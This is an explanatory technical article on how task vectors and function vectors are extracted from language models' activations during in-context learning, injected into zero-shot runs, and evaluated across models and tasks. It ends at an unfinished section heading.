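# How task vectors work in the in-context learning of language models

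## In-context learning and the vectors found inside it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the text "bonjour → hello, merci → thanks, chat →", a capable model continues with "cat", although nothing in the prompt mentions French, English or translation. The two completed pairs are called demonstrations, and "chat" is the query, the new input that needs an output. Without the demonstrations, the prompt is only "chat →", which researchers call a zero-shot prompt. It gives little indication that the task is translation, so the next word could just as well be "noir", "chien" or something related to "chat" in its English sense of a conversation.

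A task vector can replace the demonstrations in a prompt. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher takes such a list from runs with French–English demonstrations and injects it into a run on the prompt "chat →", which has no demonstrations. The injected list is either added to the activations in that run or substituted for them. If the injection works, the model answers "cat".

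*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) defines a task as a mapping g from inputs to outputs, both drawn from the model's vocabulary. A prompt with n demonstrations lists n pairs (x, g(x)) and then one more input, and the correct answer is the value of g for that input. In the example, g(chat) = cat. The mapping has a set of possible outputs (here, the English words), which researchers call the output space, and a rule that pairs each input with one output. Much of the dispute about task vectors comes from the possibility that a vector conveys the output space without the rule.

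### From prompt to answer

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers that predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up a vector of d numbers for each token in the prompt, its embedding. From there on, every token position has a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. At a given position, layer l updates it as follows:

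h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + a_(l,1) + … + a_(l,J)

Here h_l is the stream after layer l, m_l is the output of that layer's MLP (a small feed-forward network), and the remaining terms are the outputs of its J attention heads. Over all layers, the final state is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Each term stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Injection uses this structure by adding another term, which can be any vector with the same number of dimensions as the stream.

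Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, multiplies the state at each by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the head's output at position i as the sum over j ≤ i of a_(i,j) x_j W_OV, where x_j is the state at position j, a_(i,j) is its weight and W_OV is the learned matrix. When interpretability researchers say a head "reads" from one position and "writes" to another, they mean only this operation.

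An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern in the state, and the MLP adds the matching row of the second matrix when that pattern is present.

In the example, the model predicts the answer at the final arrow, and the embedding of an arrow holds nothing about French or cats. Attention heads must have brought in any information the state at that position contains about the demonstrations or "chat". In the zero-shot run, the heads can still fetch "chat" from the position before, but they have no demonstrations to draw on. An injected vector supplies the information missing because there are no demonstrations.

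After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step compactly:

p = softmax(W_U LN(h_L))

LN is the final normalisation. In its standard form, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Many current models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. W_U is the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying W_U by the normalised state gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

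Only the differences between logits affect the model's output probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Adding 2 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by e², about 7.4. This can look like a small or a large effect when measured in probability, since it raises a token from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 30% to about 76%. Partly for this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the difference between two tokens' logits most when measuring the effect of a change inside the model.

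The unembedding is linear and the final state is a sum, so each term of the sum contributes separately to the logits. This holds only if the divisor in the normalisation is treated as a constant, since it depends on the whole state. An injected vector can therefore affect the output in two ways. It can pass through the residual stream to the unembedding and directly raise the logits of some tokens. It also changes the input to every later attention head and MLP, and the resulting changes in their outputs affect the logits too.

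### Activation patching and ablation

An activation can contain information that the model does not use to produce its answer. To test whether the answer depends on that information, researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves an activation at one layer and position from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with that value in the same place. If the output moves towards "Paris", the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. In practice, researchers repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

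In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the effect of patching a component c is

diff( f(x), f(x | do(f^c(x) = h̃)) )

where f(x) is the model's normal output on the prompt x, and "do" means that the researcher forces the component's output to the value h̃ and lets the rest of the run proceed from there. The function "diff" can be a change in probability, a change in a logit difference, or a measure of how far apart the two output distributions lie.

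Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with an uninformative value, either zero or the output's average over many prompts. The researcher then checks what the model does worse. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better founded, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ablation can push the model into internal states that ordinary text would never produce. The output may then get worse because the state is unusual, rather than because the model lacks specific information.

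Patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the Colosseum prompt. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" locates what selects the attribute to recall.

This advice is hard to follow with task vectors. A prompt full of French–English pairs and the bare prompt "chat →" differ in at least three ways: the first has a format of short pairs, contains English words after arrows, and follows a translation rule. A vector copied from one run to the other could carry any or all of these. A researcher also can't safely copy the state from a run on the same query, because late in that run the final position may already hold the answer, "cat", and copying the answer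 would reveal nothing about the task. Extraction methods therefore use other queries or average over many.

The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying an activation from a run where the model succeeds into one where it fails tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying from the failing run into the successful one tests whether the replaced activation is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

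If two heads deliver the same information and either one is enough, patching in one of them restores the answer, but ablating it does no harm because the other still supplies the information. Something similar happens in real models, which can have backup heads that become active only after researchers disable the usual one. A head can also be necessary but not sufficient. In a toy circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda use, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. If a researcher corrupts both words and then restores only the head's output, the neuron still lacks "Peace" and the answer does not return.

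A successful injection shows that the vector is sufficient to produce the effect in that prompt, with the rest of the model intact. It does not show that the model needs the vector when the demonstrations are present, since attention heads in later layers could also draw on the demonstrations directly. It also does not show that the vector contains the French–English dictionary, which may be stored in the later layers' weights that the injection leaves unchanged.

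### Two papers and a borrowed name

Two groups arrived at the idea independently in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, came to it from learning theory. They proposed that a model T, given demonstrations S and a query x, can be split into two stages:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The first stage, A, compresses the demonstrations into a vector that does not depend on the query. The second stage, f, uses this vector to apply the rule to the query without going back to the demonstrations. A transformer need not work this way, because attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query. It could compare the query with each demonstration and imitate the nearest one, without forming a compressed rule. Hendel and his co-authors used the whole residual-stream state at one layer as the vector. They said they had no explanation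 for how the model forms or uses it.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started from an analogy with programming, where a program can carry a short reference to a function and use it to call the function later. They argued that transformers contain a rudimentary version of such references. Their function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a small set of attention heads, which they selected by patching. In their view, the vector "triggers" a procedure that other parts of the model carry out. This claim about mechanism goes further than the observation that the model gives the right answer after the vector is injected.

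The name "task vector" is older than either paper, and it first meant something else. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it for a difference between weights. They fine-tuned a model on a task, which means training it further on data for that task, and subtracted the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Adding τ, usually multiplied by a scaling factor, to the weights of a model with the same architecture changes how that model behaves on every input. This vector has as many entries as the model has weights, and computing it requires fine-tuning. The activation version has only as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, needs no fine-tuning, and affects only the run that receives it. In a footnote, Hendel and colleagues justified reusing the term by pointing to the similar motivation.

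Both meanings remain in use. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) defines a task vector as a weight difference. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) mentions that definition but studies vectors from activations. Results about one kind of vector do not apply to the other.

### A kind of output, or a mapping?

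Todd and colleagues asked early on whether their vectors trigger a real function or merely shift the model's output towards certain words. For example, a vector might make the model find the English word for a particular French one, or it might only make English words more likely in general. Two years later, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) still complained in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* that earlier studies rarely explain how task vectors influence the model's computation.

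Both can rank "cat" first. Suppose the bare prompt "chat →" gives five candidate tokens the logits in the second column below. The numbers are invented.

| Token | No vector | Vector favours English words | Vector induces translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| noir | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| chien | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| cat | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| dog | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| house | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In the third column, the vector adds 5 points to every English word, whatever the query. "Cat" wins because the query "chat" had already put it ahead of the other English words. In the last column, only the translation of the query gains points. The top answer is "cat" in both columns, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Testing more words may not distinguish them either, because if "chien →" already favours "dog" among the English words, the uniform boost will produce the right answer there too.

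The two cases give the same top answer but different scores below it. The gap between "cat" and "dog" is 2 points both without the vector and under the uniform boost, but it grows to 7 when the vector induces translation. The top answers should also differ on queries where the correct word is not already the likeliest English word. For example, the French word "pain" means bread. If the prompt "pain →" makes "ache" the likeliest English continuation, a vector that raises the scores of all English words equally will leave "ache" ahead of "bread", and only a vector that gets the model to translate will reverse that order.

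## How task vectors are extracted and injected

An extraction method has to capture what the demonstrations contribute without also capturing the answer to one particular query. Write h_l(S, x) for the residual-stream state at the final position after layer l when the prompt contains demonstrations S and query x, and h_l(x) for the same state in the zero-shot run. Most methods compute a vector v from runs with demonstrations and use it to change h_l(x). Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write the injection step as one formula:

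h_l(x) ← α h_l(x) + λ v

Setting α = 0 replaces the state with v, while α = 1 keeps the original state and adds v to it. The scale λ is usually 1.

### Replacing the state at the arrow

Hendel and colleagues used replacement. Their procedure, applied to French–English translation, goes as follows.

1. Write a prompt with demonstrations S and a dummy query x′, such as "bonjour → hello, merci → thanks, maison →".
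2. Run the model and save the state at the last arrow after layer L: v = h_L(S, x′).
3. Run the model on the zero-shot prompt "chat →" and overwrite the state at the arrow after layer L: h_L(x) ← v.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and take the model's top token as its answer.
5. Try every L on a development set (queries kept apart from the final test) and keep the layer with the highest accuracy.

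The dummy query guards against copying the test query's answer along with the saved state. If the dummy is "maison", any answer in that state would be "house", which is wrong for the test query and would lower the measured accuracy. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query during extraction, but this worked poorly.

Replacing the state at the arrow discards everything the zero-shot run had gathered there, including anything earlier heads had fetched from "chat". Heads after layer L must fetch the query again from the query's own position, which the injection doesn't change. L must be late enough that the state contains enough information about the task, but early enough that the remaining layers can fetch the query and produce its answer. In the LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer even though the models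 have different numbers of layers.

### Averages and differences of states

Todd and colleagues began with a simpler method, which they call the layer average.

1. Collect a set P_t of prompts that demonstrate task t, each ending in a query, and keep only those the model answers correctly.
2. Average the final-position states at layer l: h̄_l = (1/|P_t|) Σ h_l(p), summing over the prompts p in P_t.
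3. Add the average to the state in a zero-shot run: h_l(x) ← h_l(x) + h̄_l.

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, adding the average for antonyms at layer 12 produced the right antonym on 24.3% of zero-shot prompts.

Averaging states across prompts dilutes the content of any single query but keeps what the prompts have in common, including their format, their final symbol and possibly the output space. If the states already contain partly computed answers, averaging over "cat", "dog" and "house" removes most of what distinguishes these words and leaves what English words share. An averaged vector may therefore give good results even if it carries little besides the output space.

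The layer average also adds one whole state to another, so anything present in both runs counts twice. A mean difference avoids this by subtracting the zero-shot states.

1. For n queries x_i, save the state with demonstrations, h_l(S_i, x_i), and the state without them, h_l(x_i).
2. Average the differences: v = (1/n) Σ [h_l(S_i, x_i) − h_l(x_i)].
3. Add v to the state of a new query: h_l(x) ← h_l(x) + v.

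The difference is the average change that the demonstrations cause at that layer and position. Yang and colleagues use a version without averaging, v = h_l(S, x′) − h_l(x), where x′ is a dummy query and x is the test query. Adding this v to h_l(x) leaves h_l(S, x′), so it is the same operation as replacement. In the averaged version, the subtracted states come from other queries, so the test query's own state stays in place.

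### Summing the outputs of selected heads

Much of a residual-stream state may be unrelated to the task, so Todd and colleagues built their function vector from a few selected attention heads.

1. For every head j in every layer l, average its output at the final position over the prompts for task t: ā_lj = (1/|P_t|) Σ a_lj(p).
2. Make corrupted prompts p̃ by shuffling the outputs among the demonstrations, so that the inputs no longer predict them.
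3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average ā_lj, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer y rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect: CIE(a_lj | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_lj := ā_lj)[y] − f(p̃)[y].
4. Average the CIE over the corrupted prompts for each task and then over tasks. This gives the head's average indirect effect, AIE(a_lj).
5. Take the set A of heads with the highest AIE and sum their average outputs for the task: v_t = Σ ā_lj, over the heads in A.
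6. Add v_t to the final position's state in a new run, at a layer about a third of the way through the model.

Here f(p)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y after prompt p. In an invented example, if inserting a head's average output raises the correct antonym's probability on a corrupted prompt from 4% to 10%, that head's CIE is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged the output of each GPT-J head over 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, and measured the effects on 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks. They kept ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 heads for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

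The AIE averages over tasks, so the same heads are used for every task and only their average outputs differ. The type of corruption also affects which heads are selected. A prompt with shuffled country–capital pairs still shows that the outputs are capitals, so a head that only signalled "the answer is a capital" would add less there than in an empty prompt. The selection should therefore favour heads that carry information about how inputs relate to outputs, although it can't guarantee this.

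The chosen heads lie in different layers, but their summed outputs are added at a single layer. This only makes sense if nearby layers represent information in roughly the same way. Todd and colleagues support this assumption with an earlier finding that swapping adjacent transformer layers changes little. Yang and colleagues criticize a different step, scoring heads one at a time, because it ignores how the heads interact.

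### Training a vector directly

Yang and colleagues drop extraction altogether and train a vector θ by gradient descent.

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and create a vector θ with as many entries as the residual stream.
2. Add θ to the state there while the model processes a zero-shot query x whose correct answer y is known.
3. Adjust θ to reduce −log p(y | x, θ), leaving the model's own weights unchanged, and repeat over many training queries.
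4. Add the finished θ to zero-shot runs on new queries.

The researchers compared the trained vector with two extracted vectors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, adding each at layer 16 of 32. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 83.5% with the trained vector, 37.8% with the state-based vector and 37.3% with the function vector. With eight demonstrations in the prompt and no added vector, the model scored slightly under 80%. When the researchers added the vectors at the fourth token instead of the last, the trained vector still reached 78.4%, while both extracted vectors fell below 3%.

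These results show that adding a single vector at layer 16 can be enough for these tasks, and that a better vector exists than either extraction method found. But they don't show that demonstrations produce anything like the trained vector, because its training never uses a prompt with demonstrations and gradient descent can find any direction that raises the score. Trained vectors are therefore better suited to studying what later layers can do with an injected vector, as Yang and colleagues went on to do, than to studying in-context learning itself.

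### The founding results

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, grammatical changes, facts such as capitals, and simple operations on letters and lists. They used seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. Their injected vectors kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models without demonstrations or an injected vector reached only 10–20%. The vectors were also fairly stable when they made 50 per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

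Todd and colleagues reported averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model and prompt | No vector | Layer average | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), zero-shot | 6.7% | not reported | 57.1% |
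| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), zero-shot | 8.2% | not reported | 83.8% |

The percentages cover only queries the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Results without this filter were similar. When an answer had several tokens, only the first had to be correct.

The layer average did poorly on zero-shot prompts but doubled GPT-J's accuracy on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. Those demonstrations already supply the format and the output space, so the layer average may convey some of the relation between inputs and outputs but be too weak to set up the whole task alone. The choice of layer may also have lowered its accuracy. The function vector was injected into GPT-J at layer 9 in this comparison, whereas the layer average had reached its 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12.

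Function vectors also worked in prompts very unlike the ones they came from. Across 20 other query formats, they raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to an average of 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. Todd and colleagues then placed a word x in ordinary sentences and added the antonym vector at the last token and every token the model generated after it. They counted a trial as successful if the antonym of x appeared within five tokens.

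| Sentence to complete | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence calls for a synonym, but the model gives an antonym about half the time. The vector can therefore override an explicit cue for a different task, as well as help the model guess an ambiguous one.

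The same paper reports that function vectors had little effect in GPT-J on four tasks: finding synonyms, classifying sentiment, naming an athlete's sport and making a word's first letter lower-case. They also worked poorly when the model had to pick the last word from a list and then transform it. Accuracy at putting the last verb in the past tense was 89% with ten demonstrations and 18% with the function vector. For making the last noun plural, the figures were 90% and 28%. A vector extracted from the full task evidently failed to convey the selection and the transformation together.

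### Reliability across models

The original papers covered a few models. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and the state-replacement method on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks, mostly translation, plus antonyms, past tenses and capitals, and injected at every layer. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and the scale λ from 0.5 to 64. The table shows the share of model–task pairs in which accuracy with injection exceeded a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five demonstrations.

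| Fraction of five-shot accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | State replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Even these figures use the best result from all the settings Da Silva and colleagues tried. Without a search over heads and scale, function vectors reached half of five-shot accuracy in fewer than half of the pairs.

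The best settings varied widely. In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3, the function vector for capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, more than a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. This conflicts with the idea that only a few heads carry the task information. Across models, translation from English into another language needed more heads than translation into English, and in many models it worked poorly at any setting. State replacement was more stable in larger models and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant tended to improve results with function vectors and worsen them with state replacement. The researchers found no architectural feature that explained the differences between models.

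Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind both methods are flawed. Their results rule out a universal recipe with a fixed layer, head count and scale. They are weaker evidence about whether models use compact task representations, because extraction can fail even when a suitable vector exists. For example, in Yang and colleagues' comparison, training more than doubled the accuracy of both extracted vectors at the same layer of the same model.

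### Selecting heads by unusual behaviour

Measuring the CIE requires a separate patched run for every head and every corrupted prompt. A cheaper method appeared in September 2026, when Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, proposed looking for heads that behave unusually during a task. They first estimate what each head typically writes at a given token, using its attention weights and outputs averaged over a large body of ordinary text. For prompts ending in a colon, they then compute

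r_lj = ā_lj − â_lj(":")

where ā_lj is the head's average output at the final colon of the task prompts and â_lj(":") is its expected output at a colon in general. They keep the heads for which r_lj is longest. This takes one run per task prompt and needs no corrupted prompts. The vector for injection can be the sum of the heads' average outputs, as in a function vector, or the sum of the deviations r_lj.

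The table shows zero-shot accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each method selected ten attention heads, and the vector is the plain sum of their average outputs.

| Task | Heads selected by AIE | Heads selected by deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 79% |
| Capital | 91% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 96% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 0% |
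| English to French | 0% | 38% |

The two selection methods chose many of the same heads in GPT-J and were equally accurate there, but their accuracy differed widely in Gemma, although the abstract calls it comparable. In Gemma, selection by deviation failed almost completely on capitals and currencies, and selection by AIE failed on French. Using deviations in place of average outputs raised the accuracy of the AIE-selected heads from 57% to 82% on antonyms and from 7% to 38% on currencies, but it did not help the deviation-selected heads on capitals or currencies.

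In Gemma, the two methods each selected ten heads but had only two or three in common, and the heads selected by deviation were in earlier layers. For antonyms, both sets of heads produced a vector that worked, so the function vector for a task is not unique.

Adler and colleagues also tested the smallest GPT-2 model. After they injected the deviation vector for capitals, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. At that scale, the vector conveyed the kind of answer but not the mapping from query to answer. The larger models in the study gave the correct capital with some of the vectors.

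### Tasks that need more than one vector

A vector added at one position has a structural limit, which becomes visible in the weighted sum that a single attention head outputs. In a prompt with demonstrations, for a head with weight α_i on position i and the vector z_i from there, the sum is

u = Σ α_i z_i

Split this sum into the demonstration positions and all the others. Let b be the part that comes from the demonstrations, and let w be the total weight on the other positions. If the head could not attend to the demonstrations, its weights on the other positions would keep their proportions but grow to add up to 1, so each would become α_i / w. Call the resulting output u′. Then

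u = w u′ + b

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity, which holds exactly for every head and every prompt. Demonstrations add b to a head's output and shrink u′, the output the head would have had without them, by a factor of w. If 80% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, w is 0.2 and u′ shrinks to a fifth of its size. A fixed added vector can imitate b but cannot reproduce the shrinking, because the amount to remove, (1 − w)u′, depends on the query.

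A task operator, in their terminology, is a stored set of these scalings and additions.

1. Run prompts with demonstrations and record w and b for every head in every layer, at each token from the query onwards.
2. Average them over prompts. Each fixed token of the query's template (such as an arrow) keeps its own averages, while the words of the query share one set and the tokens of the generated answer share another.
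3. In a zero-shot run, replace each head's output u₀ with w̄ u₀ + b̄ at the matching positions, where w̄ and b̄ are the stored averages.

The stored numbers are the same for all queries, but w̄ multiplies an output that depends on the current one. With eight demonstrations, Xiong and colleagues obtained these accuracies in Qwen3-8B, which scored zero on all four tasks without help:

| Task | Demonstrations in the prompt | State replacement | Function vector | Task operator |
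|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 68.8% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% |
| Upper case | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Reverse a sequence | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Remove duplicates | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |

With single vectors, the model changed case almost as well as with demonstrations but lost most of its ability to reverse a sequence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 58.8% without demonstrations, 73.7% with state replacement, 78.6% with the task operator and 90.8% with demonstrations. The operator's advantage on removing duplicates is less certain than it appears in the table, because results depend on which demonstrations the researchers draw. Over ten random draws with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the operator averaged 26.9% and the function vector 16.6%, with standard deviations of 9.8 and 5.1 points.

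The task operator differs from a single vector in its scaling and in the number of places where it acts, so Xiong and colleagues tested these differences separately in Qwen3-4B. Restricted to the template tokens, the operator still reached 67.2% on translation, but accuracy fell to zero on all five non-reasoning tasks when they kept only the scaling or only the addition. They infer that the scaling is essential, but the comparison can't establish this for task vectors in general, because the function vector, which only adds, reached 94.5% on upper case in the same model. The failure shows that additions computed for every layer stop working without the matching scalings, though one vector added at one layer may still work well.

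Translation accuracy was 67.2% whether the operator was applied to all tokens or only to the template. For sequence reversal, accuracy fell from 39.1% with the operator on all tokens to 18.0% when it was not applied to the answer tokens, and to 8.6% when it was not applied to the query words. The query words come before the arrow, so a vector injected at the arrow cannot change how the model processes them.

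## How demonstrations are combined into a task vector

In the prompt "bonjour → hello, merci → thanks, chat →", a few attention heads write the function vector at the last arrow. Their attention weights indicate where the information comes from. Todd and colleagues selected ten of these heads in GPT-J and found that they attend most strongly to the demonstrations' outputs, which are "hello" and "thanks" in this example.

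Although this seems to favour the view that the vector carries only a kind of output, a head that attends only to outputs can still pass on how each output relates to its input. By the middle layers, the state at "hello" can also contain information about "bonjour", which earlier heads have brought there. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for this in LLaMA 7B by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the weight matters for the answer. At layer 10, the important weights linked each output to its own input–output pair. At layer 12, just before the layer where injection worked best, they linked the last arrow to all the outputs.

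### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads, which researchers had already linked to in-context learning, would also attend to the demonstrations' outputs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by how they copy. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. At the last arrow of the translation prompt, such a head attends to the words after the earlier arrows, "hello" and "thanks", but copying either word would give the wrong answer. A head that conveys the task could show the same attention pattern on this prompt, so Todd and colleagues also ran their selected heads on other text with repeated tokens. Some of the heads did not show the induction pattern there.

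Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score induction, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured each head's attention to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To score function-vector heads, they measured each head's causal indirect effect on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since heads in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

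This correlation made the results of earlier ablation studies misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy with ten demonstrations fell, but most of the drop came from heads that also scored highly as function-vector heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with over a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

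These ablations provide evidence that models need function-vector heads when demonstrations are present, which injection cannot show. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads by their effect on correct answers, but induction heads only by where they attend. Although they used separate tasks for selection and testing, heads chosen by their effect on answers are still likely to matter more.

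Function-vector heads also appear later in training than induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, while no induction head developed into a strong function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but this does not explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

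### Adding up single demonstrations

If function-vector heads gather information from every demonstration, each demonstration might contribute separately to the vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests this using the function vector of a single prompt instead of an average over many prompts.

1. Sum the outputs of the selected heads at the prompt's final position to get v.
2. Block the final position's attention to every demonstration except the i-th, leaving the query visible, and compute the sum again to get v_i.
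3. Find the weights w_1, …, w_n for which Σ w_i v_i comes closest to v. Use the same weights for a whole batch of prompts.

In Gemma 2 2B, with three to ten demonstrations, the weighted sums closely matched the full vectors. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction), and the weighted sums explained at least 87.5% of the variance. Injecting a weighted sum into a zero-shot prompt recovered most of the full vector's accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, covering two tasks and two Gemma models, accuracy with the weighted sums was 82% to 112% of accuracy with the full vectors.

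A single set of weights fits many prompts, which the definition of attention does not guarantee. Attention always adds up its inputs, but the weights in that sum depend on the whole prompt. When the researchers hide some demonstrations, the remaining positions receive more attention, and the balance between them can change.

The researchers then tried to reconstruct each prompt's vector from the contributions in a different prompt. The reconstruction still explained around 70–80% of the variance, and its cosine similarity to the actual vector was often 0.80–0.85. Much of what a demonstration contributes is therefore shared across prompts for the same task. The shared part could be the rule, the output space or merely the format.

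The weights change when some demonstrations reveal more about the task than others. For example, "let → let" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "make → made" rules out copying. The table shows the fitted weights for prompts with five demonstrations. In the ambiguous past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations rule out copying.

| Task | Attention between demonstrations | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
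|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | blocked | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals | allowed | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense | blocked | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense | allowed | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Later demonstrations tend to get more weight when each demonstration is processed in isolation. When demonstrations can draw on earlier ones, the two informative past-tense pairs get about 77% of the total weight. The heads' attention also shifts toward informative demonstrations. In prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them informative, those three received 32% of the attention to demonstrations when the demonstrations were processed in isolation and 61% when they could draw on earlier ones.

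Context could improve the vector by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to or what information they fetch from each one. The researchers separated these effects by taking the attention weights from one kind of run and the fetched information from the other. They tested 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, and number and placement of demonstrations. Better attention weights raised injection accuracy by at least five points in 146 of them. Changes in the fetched information did so in 56, and in 53 of those the attention weights did too. On unambiguous tasks, neither effect reached five points in 48 of 90 combinations.

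In an exploratory experiment, the researchers replaced only the part of the final position's state that determines where its heads attend. The replacement came from prompts whose demonstrations showed a different mapping, such as copying the input or reversing the pair. Attention and injection accuracy often stayed within a few points of their original values, so the heads do not seem to need the correct rule at the final position to attend to useful demonstrations. If the function vector contains that rule, the rule probably comes from the information the heads retrieve.

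If a vector is roughly an average of many contributions, adding demonstrations should make it more stable. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports this pattern in residual-stream states, where vectors for the same task varied less and vectors for different tasks moved further apart as the number of demonstrations grew. Injecting the mean of many vectors also worked better than injecting individual ones, possibly in part because the mean averages out the content of single queries.

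### Heads that suppress the correct answer

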